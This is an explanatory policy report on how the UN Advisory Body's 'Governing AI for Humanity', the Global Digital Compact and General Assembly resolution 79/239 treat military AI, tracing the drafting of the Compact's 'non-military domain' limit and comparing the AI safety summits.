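# Military AI in the UN Advisory Body's Report, the Global Digital Compact and Resolution 79/239

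## What are these three UN texts, and where else were states discussing military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI), which the United Nations (UN) calls AI in the "military domain", is the use of AI by armed forces for tasks ranging from logistics and sorting intelligence to choosing targets. Between September and December 2024, the UN produced three texts that show how it handles the subject. *Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 19 September, is a report by the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of experts. Three days later, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement about digital technology in general. On 24 December, the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain.

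The experts discussed military AI but made no formal recommendation on it. The states that negotiated the Compact limited it to the "non-military domain", and the Assembly began a separate discussion of military AI with resolution 79/239. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly had not considered the subject before the session that opened in September 2024. Several smaller groups of states had already discussed it outside the UN.

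### The Advisory Body

Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He formed one in 2023, after his staff put out a public call for members, the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. People could nominate an expert or themselves until 31 August. Member states could also nominate people, and Guterres chose the members. The call gave vague criteria, saying nominees would be judged on their "suitability, capacity and willingness" to contribute. In a letter to Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, civil society organisations objected to the short window for nominations and the lack of information on how the UN would select people (Global Partners Digital, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

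The UN reports more than 2,000 nominations for the advisory body, which had 39 members from 33 countries. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Anna Abramova, who directed the AI centre at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. Other members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Gill, whose office housed the secretariat. Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired the body.

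The Advisory Body's members all served in their personal capacity, so a minister's signature did not commit a government. They presented their final report as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, includes the body's terms of reference at the back. Guterres asked for analysis and recommendations on "the international governance of artificial intelligence", with no exception for military uses. But the members also had to respect "current UN structures" and avoid duplicating existing forums, and the UN already had forums for weapons.

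When the UN (2023) announced the body, it promised preliminary recommendations by the end of the year and final ones by summer 2024, ahead of the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York that September. The members first met on 27 October 2023 and published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, 2023), in December. They set out five guiding principles and listed functions that international institutions for AI should perform, but did not propose any single institution. They also named the autonomous targeting of human beings by machines as a "red line".

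The Advisory Body then held consultations before its final report. *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a summary by the sustainable development think tank IISD, lists 18 expert discussions on particular topics, more than 50 consultation sessions and written submissions from over 150 organisations.

### What the texts oblige states to do

None of the three texts is legally binding on states. The Advisory Body's report is advice from individuals.

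The Compact has more standing because governments negotiated and adopted it. In the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, they committed to five objectives, from closing digital divides to improving international governance of AI, and set a 2030 deadline for many of the actions. The Compact later led to two UN bodies on AI governance, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration in which leaders made 56 pledges to act, according to the UN's *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. Both texts are non-binding, and Euronews (2024) noted that this made it unclear whether member states would carry them out.

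The Pact is a General Assembly resolution, number 79/1, so the Compact has the same legal status as resolution 79/239. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and "make recommendations" to members. Only the Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind them.

The General Assembly has real power inside the UN. It approves the budget, sets the share each member must pay, creates new bodies and gives the Secretary-General work to do. But it cannot make a government disclose a targeting system or stop buying one. It can order a report, as it did in resolution 79/239, and call a meeting, which governments may attend or ignore.

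The Assembly cannot compel states to act, so the effect of its resolutions depends a good deal on how many states agree. The Charter requires a two-thirds majority for recommendations on peace and security, but diplomats usually seek broader support. According to the UN's guide to decision-making, about 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions are adopted by consensus, meaning without a vote. The UN reasons there that states are less likely to act on a text they did not vote for.

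Consensus is a weaker condition than unanimity because a state can dislike a text and still let it through. For example, on the day the Pact was adopted, Russia's representative told the Assembly that "no one is happy with this text" and proposed an amendment on non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty, with support from Iran, North Korea and Syria. The amendment failed, and the Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus (UN, 2024).

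### Why "military AI" is wider than "autonomous weapons"

For most of the past decade, diplomats who discussed AI and war were discussing autonomous weapons. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the term usually means weapons that, after someone switches them on, can identify targets, select among them and attack with no further human involvement. This survey is a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

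A program that recommends targets might take in drone video and intercepted radio signals, mark the vehicles it classifies as enemy rocket launchers, rank them, and show the top few to a commander. If the commander approves one and a gun crew fires an ordinary shell at it, no weapon has selected and engaged a target by itself, because a person decided on the strike and other people carried it out. On the usual description, the program is not an autonomous weapon, or even a weapon.

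It is clearly military AI, though. UNODA lists "decision support systems" among the military applications of AI, and this one influences whom the gun crew kills. If the classifier mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the commander may not notice, especially with only a few seconds to check each entry. Governments also worry about this. Bruun and colleagues report that when Guterres collected views on military AI in 2025, many contributors saw the risks mainly in AI that supports decisions on the use of force. The dangers they listed included having less time to make such decisions.

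A drone that uses the same recognition software to attack whatever it classifies as a launcher, with no approval step, is an autonomous weapon. The two systems fall under different UN discussions, even though their classifiers may be identical and have the same error rate.

Much other military AI, such as software for logistics, training or cyber defence, involves no target. Some of it is hard to distinguish from civilian work. UNODA's examples of "military and security applications" include counter-piracy and border security, which a coastguard or the police handle in many countries.

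States also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In talks in Geneva in 2025, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets. Most others, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the talks too much. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which most states wanted to drop because it might exclude weapons that only injure people or damage property from the rules. Bruun and colleagues interpret these disputes over wording as disagreements about which weapons a future agreement should leave out. A narrow definition would also leave more systems in the broader category of military AI, where states have done much less work.

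### Which part of the UN handles what

The General Assembly divides most of its agenda among six committees, which include every member state and send draft resolutions back to the full Assembly. According to the UN's *Six Main Committees*, the First Committee handles disarmament and international security, the Second economic questions, and the Third social and humanitarian ones. Development falls mainly to the Second. Resolution 79/239 came through the First Committee.

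The full Assembly takes some matters directly, as it did in 2024 with two resolutions on civilian AI. Resolution 78/265 is on AI for sustainable development, and resolution 78/311 is on helping countries build up their AI capacity. Bruun and colleagues describe the result as "a clear separation" within the UN between military AI governance and civilian AI governance.

States discuss autonomous weapons separately in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty through which they ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Since 2017 a group of government experts has led the treaty's work on what the UN calls "lethal autonomous weapons systems". For 2024 to 2026 the treaty's members told the group to draw up elements of an "instrument", leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so a single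 government can hold up its work.

That is one reason why some states like to bring the matter to New York, where the Assembly can outvote objectors and every UN member has a mission. Austria and a group of other states sponsored Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and 2024, but most governments continued to treat the Geneva group as the main forum. The UN keeps autonomous weapons quite separate from AI in the military domain. UNODA, for example, does not count the 2023 resolution as one on military AI.

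The Security Council can discuss any threat to peace, and it held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, initiated by the United Kingdom, and in December 2024, initiated by the United States. But until resolution 79/239, a diplomat worried about the program that recommends targets had no regular UN forum in which to raise it, because the Geneva group's mandate was for autonomous weapons and the Assembly's AI resolutions dealt with development.

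### Two series of summits outside the UN

Governments were meanwhile holding two series of AI summits, which are easy to confuse partly because Seoul hosted one from each in 2024.

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where the main subject was the risks of the most capable AI models. It co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third, renamed the "AI Action Summit", in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth, the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi in February 2026.

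The Netherlands and South Korea, which later sponsored resolution 79/239, started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the second in Seoul in September 2024. The third, postponed from September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

The two series have separate agendas and declarations, and signing up to one does not commit a government to anything in the other. The United States also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments outside both series.

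### Timeline, February 2023 to December 2024

| Date | Event | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit in The Hague | Military AI |
| July 2023 | The Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI | AI, peace and security |
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres announces the Advisory Body | AI in general |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | Advanced AI models |
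| 9 November 2023 | The United States issues its Political Declaration with other states | Military AI |
| December 2023 | The Advisory Body publishes its interim report | AI in general |
| 22 December 2023 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/241 | Autonomous weapons |
| March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265 | Civilian AI |
| May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom host the second AI safety summit in Seoul | Advanced AI models |
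| July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311 | Civilian AI |
| 9 September 2024 | The second REAIM summit opens in Seoul | Military AI |
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report | AI in general |
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future and the Compact | Digital technology, "non-military domain" |
| 2 December 2024 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/62 | Autonomous weapons |
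| 24 December 2024 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/239 | Military AI |

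## What did "Governing AI for Humanity" say about military AI, and what did its recommendations leave out?

"Governing AI for Humanity", the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, puts most of its discussion of military AI on a single page, in a text box headed "AI and national and international security" (Box 3). That page has some of the firmest language in the report, but none of its seven recommendations mentions weapons or armed forces.

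### Box 3

The Advisory Body's members began by calling many AI technologies "re-purposable", a term they meant to be stronger than "dual-use", the usual term for technology with both civilian and military uses. For example, an image classifier that counts cattle from the air may need little more than new training pictures to count tanks.

After a few lines on police and border control, "Governing AI for Humanity" turned to war and warned that AI could start new arms races, lower the threshold for conflict, blur the line between war and peace, and spread to non-state groups. It also warned that AI could lead armed forces away from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The principles at stake included distinction (attacking only fighters and military objects) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). The report did not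 rank these dangers or argue for them at length.

They then wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI", on legal and moral grounds. This clearly rules out a drone that attacks whatever its software classifies as a rocket launcher, but it is much less clear how it applies to a program that ranks targets for a commander, who formally decides but may take only a few seconds. The members knew about such programs, because they listed "AI-assisted targeting" elsewhere among the risks to human dignity and agency, but they did not say how much human judgement is enough.

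The members also called for "clear red lines" around unlawful uses, and gave the autonomous selection and engagement of targets by AI as an example. The red line in their interim report was about machines targeting human beings, but the final wording covers any target. Read literally, it would include a ship's gun that uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles by itself. It is also unclear whether the members thought such uses were already unlawful or wanted states to make them so, which matters because states that oppose a new treaty can argue that existing law is enough.

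The passage on legal reviews is more practical. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The members wanted states to pass some of this work on to manufacturers, for instance by writing legal and technical reviews into contracts. They also asked states to develop reviews of how AI is used, as well as reviews of weapons. These could cover the program that ranks targets, which a defence ministry might otherwise never review because it is not a weapon.

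"Governing AI for Humanity" asked states to develop "common understandings" of how to test, evaluate, verify and validate military AI. An agreed method is worth having even without an agreed pass mark, because two governments could both report that a classifier is 95 per cent accurate when one tested it in clear weather and the other in smoke. The report encouraged states to share good practice and help each other build capacity, but it did not propose a testing method or a forum for developing one.

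"Governing AI for Humanity" says states should control military AI throughout its life, including when they decommission it, to keep terrorists and criminals from getting powerful AI systems. It also suggests "advisory boards" that could give independent advice and scrutiny, and asks industry to consider ways of preventing misuse. Nearly all of these requests are addressed to states or companies, and none gives a task to a UN body.

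### What became of the 2026 treaty date

The only deadline in Box 3 was for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called on states to finish negotiating by 2026. The Advisory Body counted 120 member states in favour of a treaty and urged governments to follow up on the call. It did not say whether they should negotiate in Geneva, where one government can block a decision, or somewhere else.

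Governments missed the deadline. They discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in the early autumn of 2026 (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*) and met there again in November for a week-long review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference start negotiations on a set of rules. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but governments did not commit to making it binding (Associated Press, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

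Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, a Reuters story published by The News International (2026). *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gave a similar count halfway through the conference. Support had not necessarily fallen from the Advisory Body's count of 120. Only 128 countries have ratified the convention, while the UN has 193 members, so the counts probably cover different groups of states.

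Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. It was a clear failure by the standard of Box 3, because the year in which states were supposed to finish negotiating a treaty was ending and they had agreed only to keep discussing what an accord might contain.

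### The expert poll

The Advisory Body's members had good evidence that other experts worried about AI in war. From 13 to 25 May 2024, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries on the members' behalf. It asked the experts how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months.

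Three quarters of respondents were concerned or very concerned about states intentionally using AI in armed conflict, including 46 per cent who were very concerned. Only damage to the integrity of information, such as through disinformation, worried more of them (78 per cent). Inequality arising from control of AI followed at 74 per cent, and malicious use by non-state actors at 72 per cent. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, a category that excluded autonomous weapons.

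The annex to the report gives average scores by region, where 1 means "not concerned" and 5 means "very concerned". For state use of AI in armed conflict, Africans averaged 4.45 and people from Latin America and the Caribbean 4.43. The average was 4.03 in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States and Israel, and 3.93 in Asia and the Pacific. Eastern Europeans averaged 3.69, but there were only 13 of them, too few to support firm conclusions about a region that includes both Russia and Ukraine.

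Armed conflict was the top concern among respondents from outside the Western group taken together, and the third among those from inside it. The two averages differed by only 0.17 points, but combining the non-Western respondents hides larger differences between Africa and Asia. Women were more concerned than men about every harm on the list, but armed conflict ranked first for men and fourth for women.

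The respondents were a broad panel of interested people, half of them from the Western group, and cannot be taken to represent AI experts in general. The envoy's office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's contacts, including participants in the body's consultations, and then added others by referral. The question on armed conflict also gave autonomous weapons as its only example, so the answers don't show how many respondents were thinking of software that recommends targets.

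In a footnote, "Governing AI for Humanity" lists the use of AI in armed conflict among several regional priorities that the major AI governance initiatives, including the AI safety summits, had tended to neglect. The report's recommendations also leave it out.

### The seven recommendations

Each recommendation proposes a new body, meeting or framework. Several are explicitly tied to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets in areas like poverty, health and education.

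| Recommendation | What it would do | Closest it comes to military AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. International scientific panel | Publish yearly reports on AI's capabilities and risks, and quarterly digests on AI for development | No mention, though "risks" could include military ones |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and others together twice a year to discuss AI governance | A footnote names UNODA among the UN offices that could take part |
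| 3. Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI | No mention |
| 4. Capacity development network | Offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs | A footnote cites a UN disarmament fellowship as an example of existing training |
| 5. Global fund | Help countries that lack computing power, data and tools | No mention |
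| 6. Global data framework | Set common principles and standards for AI training data | No mention |
| 7. AI office | Support the other bodies and advise the Secretary-General | The executive summary says to focus on civilian AI |

These bodies could have handled some of the requests in Box 3. The standards exchange could have worked on methods for testing military AI, and the capacity network could have trained officials to carry out weapons reviews. The members did not suggest either role, although in a box about open and closed AI models they did recommend that the new scientific panel coordinate work on degrees of openness.

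Of the report's recommendations, the policy dialogue comes closest to including military AI. The members suggested that one of its two yearly meetings could concentrate on risks, and a footnote lists UN offices that could help, with UNESCO covering ethics, the human rights office human rights, and UNODA, the disarmament office, "regulating AI in military systems". In context, the members were inviting UNODA into the general discussion, not handing the matter over to it. Another footnote includes the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the 11 principles on autonomous weapons agreed under it, among the norms that could guide the dialogue. A dialogue on these lines could have discussed military AI if governments had wanted it to. When states later created the panel and the dialogue, they set the scope of both themselves.

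The AI office is the only one of the seven recommendations for which the members wrote down a limit, and it appears only in the executive summary. There they wrote that the office should partner rapidly with others and draw first on existing UN resources, and that "the focus should be on civilian applications of AI." The matching paragraph in the main text includes the points about partners and resources but not the sentence about civilian applications. The summary also names six UN bodies that could lend staff, including UNESCO and the UN Development Programme but not UNODA.

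The difference affects what the office could do. Under the formal recommendation, which is the same in the summary and the main text, it would advise the Secretary-General on "matters related to AI" and coordinate a response from the whole UN. Under the main text alone, it could have briefed him on targeting software. The summary's "focus" on civilian AI would discourage such briefings without prohibiting them. The members did not explain the difference, which could be a late political adjustment or careless editing.

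### Why the recommendations stopped there

The report does not explain why its recommendations leave out military AI, and public explanations from the body's members are hard to find. The best documentary evidence is the body's terms of reference, which told it not to duplicate existing forums. In the same document, Guterres told the body to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". The terms do not mention defence, though it is one of the clearest national prerogatives.

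The Advisory Body's members held three expert consultations on peace and security in April and May 2024, more than on any other topic, so they did not simply overlook the subject.

The rule against duplication explains part of the gap. The Geneva group had been working on autonomous weapons since 2017, so the Advisory Body had an obvious reason to support a treaty rather than propose another body to discuss one. The rule is a less convincing explanation for the rest of military AI. According to SIPRI, policymakers gave that broader subject more attention only from 2023. It still had no regular UN forum when the Advisory Body reported, and the First Committee's separate track came three months later. The members also did not apply the rule very strictly elsewhere. They proposed a standards exchange although several organisations already set standards, because those organisations needed coordinating,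 and one could make the same argument about military AI.

The recommendations may also leave out Box 3's requests because all seven recommendations would create something at the UN, while Box 3 mostly asks states to behave in certain ways. But the members could have turned at least one of those requests into an institution, such as a forum for comparing weapons reviews.

Politics seems to me a likelier reason than either, but this is an inference.

 

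The members said they wanted only a small office because governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, and because they were looking for what the UN "could realistically" achieve within a year. They also said they had considered where the UN should "step aside", but named no areas. They saw the Compact as an opportunity to put their proposals in place, but it covered only the "non-military domain", so it had no place for proposals about armed forces.

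Disagreement among the members is a weaker explanation for the omission. They came from rival powers, including the United States, China and Russia, and the report reflected only a majority consensus. But a majority accepted Box 3, which is more demanding than a cautious recommendation on military AI would have needed to be.

### The agency that the members did not recommend

Guterres had also invited detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI. The members declined to recommend one for now, but ended the report with several pages on what might make one necessary and what it could do. Military AI is much more prominent in those pages.

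"Governing AI for Humanity" compares AI with other technologies that states have regulated together. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's bargain, countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy and accept checks that nobody is diverting it to weapons. The Advisory Body's members thought this would be hard to reproduce for AI because, they wrote, nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons are likely to be neither. A military can copy a trained model onto another computer without leaving anything physical for inspectors to count, as they can with nuclear fuel rods.

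Aviation and shipping were imperfect comparisons for a different reason. In those fields, civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, but the members said this is "not the case with general-purpose AI". If a ministry can use the same language model to summarise hospital records and intercepted messages, an AI office that focuses on civilian applications will study much of the same technology as one that looks at military applications. The office could leave military uses alone, but it could not cleanly separate the model's civilian risks from its military ones.

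The agency would have had no such limit. Its possible functions included monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security or cause grave breaches of humanitarian law. Since that law applies in armed conflict, the agency would have had to look at what armed forces do. It might also have verified that states kept their obligations, investigated reports of misuse and promoted "peaceful uses of AI".

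The members said that uncontrollable AI systems, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence" might trigger such a step. These examples were not specifically military. The members also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, and suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question in the meantime.

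People who commented on the interim report told the members that treaty obligations would have to come before any UN system for monitoring and enforcement. The members wrote in a footnote that red lines for AI would be enforceable only with worldwide support and monitoring of compliance. But they recommended no monitoring for their own red line on autonomous targeting, and the treaty that might provide for it is still under discussion in Geneva.

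## Why does the Global Digital Compact stop at the "non-military domain", and how does that compare with the AI safety summits?

In the fourth paragraph of the Compact, member states described their goal of an open and safe digital future, then introduced what they would do "to achieve it in the non-military domain". The last four words restrict everything that follows. For example, the states promised to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems. A government would break that promise by letting software refuse welfare claims unchecked, but not by letting its army use software to choose targets.

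The Global Digital Compact does not define "non-military". The word "domain" suggests that the limit depends on how someone uses a system, not on who made it. The Compact would then cover a program that reads satellite images when a ministry uses it to map floods, but not when an army uses it to look for tanks. Whether the Compact applies is less clear when an intelligence agency uses the program, or when a company tests a model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

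### How the limit entered the text

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and circulated successive drafts. The limit changed a good deal between them.

| Version | Where the limit appears |
| --- | --- |
| Zero draft, April 2024 | Once, in a line about AI safety standards |
| Revision 1, May 2024 | Nowhere |
| Revision 2, 26 June 2024 | Four times: three on cybersecurity, one on AI |
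| Revision 3, 11 July 2024 | Once, in paragraph 4, covering the whole Compact |
| Final text, 22 September 2024 | The same sentence as in Revision 3 |

The Compact's zero draft proposed a yearly dialogue on AI that would promote standards on "non-military AI safety", including those developed through "national AI Safety Summits". At that stage, the non-military limit applied only to work taken over from the summits. In Revision 1, negotiators dropped both the phrase "non-military AI safety" and the reference to the summits.

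The phrase returned in Revision 2, mostly in passages about cybersecurity, such as one in which states would build up their skills "in the non-military domain". The UN's text of that draft also named international humanitarian law among the foundations of digital cooperation, which neither earlier draft had done.

The reference to humanitarian law lasted 15 days before Revision 3, published as the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), removed it and put the general limit in paragraph 4. Revision 3 also replaced "cybersecurity" in the three limited passages with phrases about the "safe, secure and resilient functioning" of digital systems, and cut a warning that manipulated information could amplify risks to international peace and security. These changes suggest that the drafters wanted to keep security matters in general out of the Compact, not only AI in war.

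The drafters put this draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline, in this case the afternoon of 16 July. The public could not read the draft during this period. In a joint letter released by ECNL (2024), a European centre for non-profit law, civil society groups complained that Revision 3 was the first revision not to have been made public. Some states objected to the draft, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that more than ten broke silence on the Compact before the summit in September. The sentence in paragraph 4 did not change after these objections.

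### Who asked for it?

It is not clear which government proposed the clause. The best public clue is a summary by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory, of what states asked for before the zero draft (*Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations*, 2024). Russia wanted the Compact not to address "international information security", a UN term for threats that include states' hostile use of digital technology. A First Committee working group already covered that subject. The summary lists no request to exclude military AI, but it covers only one day's statements and does not claim to be complete.

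The Compact's wording has an earlier source. On 21 March 2024, shortly before the zero draft came out, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The United States led the text, and more than 120 other states backed it (Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024)). In the preamble, the Assembly specified that the resolution concerned AI systems "in the non-military domain". It then listed eleven stages in the life of such a system, from pre-design to decommissioning. Revision 3 of the Compact lists the same eleven stages in the same order, so its drafters almost certainly drew on the resolution.

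The most likely explanation is that the drafters took a formula every state had just accepted for AI and extended it to all digital technology, though this is an inference. This would have suited both Russia, which wanted cyber conflict dealt with elsewhere, and the United States, which had led the resolution containing the formula. There may have been no single state behind it.

### The Pact covers what its annex leaves out

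The Compact excludes military AI, but the Pact for the Future, to which it is annexed, addresses the subject in Action 27 of its chapter on peace and security. World leaders adopted both texts on the same morning.

On autonomous weapons, they agreed only to "advance with urgency" the discussions in the existing intergovernmental process, meaning the Geneva group, with the aim of developing an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That wording leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. They did not include the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty.

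On the rest of military AI, states agreed to "continue to assess" the existing and potential risks of military applications, along with possible opportunities, throughout the systems' life cycle. They set no date for the assessment and named no body to carry it out. Still, the passage makes it hard to argue that the Compact's limit reflected a view that military AI was outside the UN's remit. States had put the subject in the disarmament chapter, where it remained a general intention until the First Committee took it up that autumn.

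### What the AI safety summits did about military uses

The AI safety summits also left out military AI, but mainly through their choice of topics. None of their main declarations contains a general exclusion like the Compact's.

The British organisers of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They were concerned that someone might misuse a model, for example to carry out a biological or cyber attack, and that people might lose control of an advanced system. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but did not discuss how their own armed forces might use the models. The signatories included the United States and China, which would have found it much harder to agree on military use.

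Military AI was still discussed outside the summit. On the opening day, US Vice-President Kamala Harris announced in a speech at the US embassy in London that some thirty countries had joined the American declaration on responsible military use of AI.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers came closer to the subject of weapons when they warned that AI models might help "non-state actors" develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Their concern was terrorists getting help from a chatbot, which has little to do with how a state's army chooses its targets. Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to assess severe risks from their models and set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable.

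France went furthest, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's main statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, listed humanitarian law among matters that needed "global reflection". France also held a separate event on military AI alongside the summit, where about two dozen states backed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems. They rejected letting a weapon make life-and-death decisions while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

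The declaration covers only weapons "completely" outside human control. It does not cover a weapon that a commander switches on and could in principle recall, even if nobody approves the individual strikes. It clearly does not cover a program that recommends targets to an officer who approves each one in a few seconds. But France did at least show that a host could put civilian and military AI on the same programme, with a separate text on weapons for the states that wanted one, without requiring states to agree on weapons before they could agree on anything else.

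India did not build on this when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It organised the summit around "people, planet and progress", with working groups on subjects such as skills, science, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI, but none on defence. By then the summits had moved far from Bletchley's agenda, and military AI had never been central to any of them.

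### The UN as a "stable home"

"Governing AI for Humanity", the Advisory Body's report, criticizes the summits and similar efforts because too few countries took part and the agendas neglected some subjects that mattered to countries that did not.

On the first complaint, the Advisory Body counted how many countries had joined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The figure of seven is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have been party to all seven. The figure of 118 is stronger evidence, since several of the other initiatives had admitted members from well beyond the G7.

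The sample included no military initiatives, so it shows who was missing from talks on civilian AI but not who took part in the military ones. The second complaint was in the footnote about neglected subjects, among which the members listed armed conflict.

They offered the UN as a "stable home" for discussion that would complement the summits, not replace them. The summits change host, name and emphasis each time, and the host decides whom to invite, whereas every government already has a seat at the UN. But the offer meant little for military AI, because the states negotiating the Compact had by then settled on a forum that also excluded it, and did so more explicitly than the summits.

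The count of 118 has remained politically relevant. China's "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 called for AI rules centred on the UN, and Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, described Beijing as exploiting the gap that the Advisory Body had found.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact committed states to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue but left the details to a later resolution. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on that resolution in 2025, and the non-military limit became stricter as the talks went on.

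The second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only recalled that the Compact applied to the non-military domain. The United Nations text of the third revision states more directly that the new resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) dates the third revision to 24 June and lists this wording among its main additions.

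Under that wording, someone could still have argued that the resolution did not address military AI and that the Panel could study it if its members wished. In the fourth revision, dated 17 July, negotiators ruled out that reading by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The UN General Assembly kept this change in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025 and published as *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

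The two countries in charge probably had some interest in the subject, since Costa Rica had hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons in 2023 and Spain was preparing to host the third REAIM summit. They probably accepted the stricter wording because other governments wanted it, or because they needed a text that nobody would oppose.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add thematic briefs. They present the report at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and others. The Panel could study how often doctors reading scans or officials deciding on benefits approve a computer's recommendation without checking it, but it could not extend the study to officers approving targets, although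 the psychology may be much the same and officers could learn something from the results.

The text passed by consensus. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, called this "a strong signal to the world", according to *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations press release on the meeting. That consensus had broken by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

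The UN scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's yearly AI for Good summit. The second is due in New York in 2027, and by November 2026 states were already arguing about the process around it.

That quarrel came to a vote in the Assembly's Second Committee. Russia had introduced a draft resolution that affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and supported the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which took the figures from the UN's press release. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. It lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and says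 the full Assembly would consider the draft in December.

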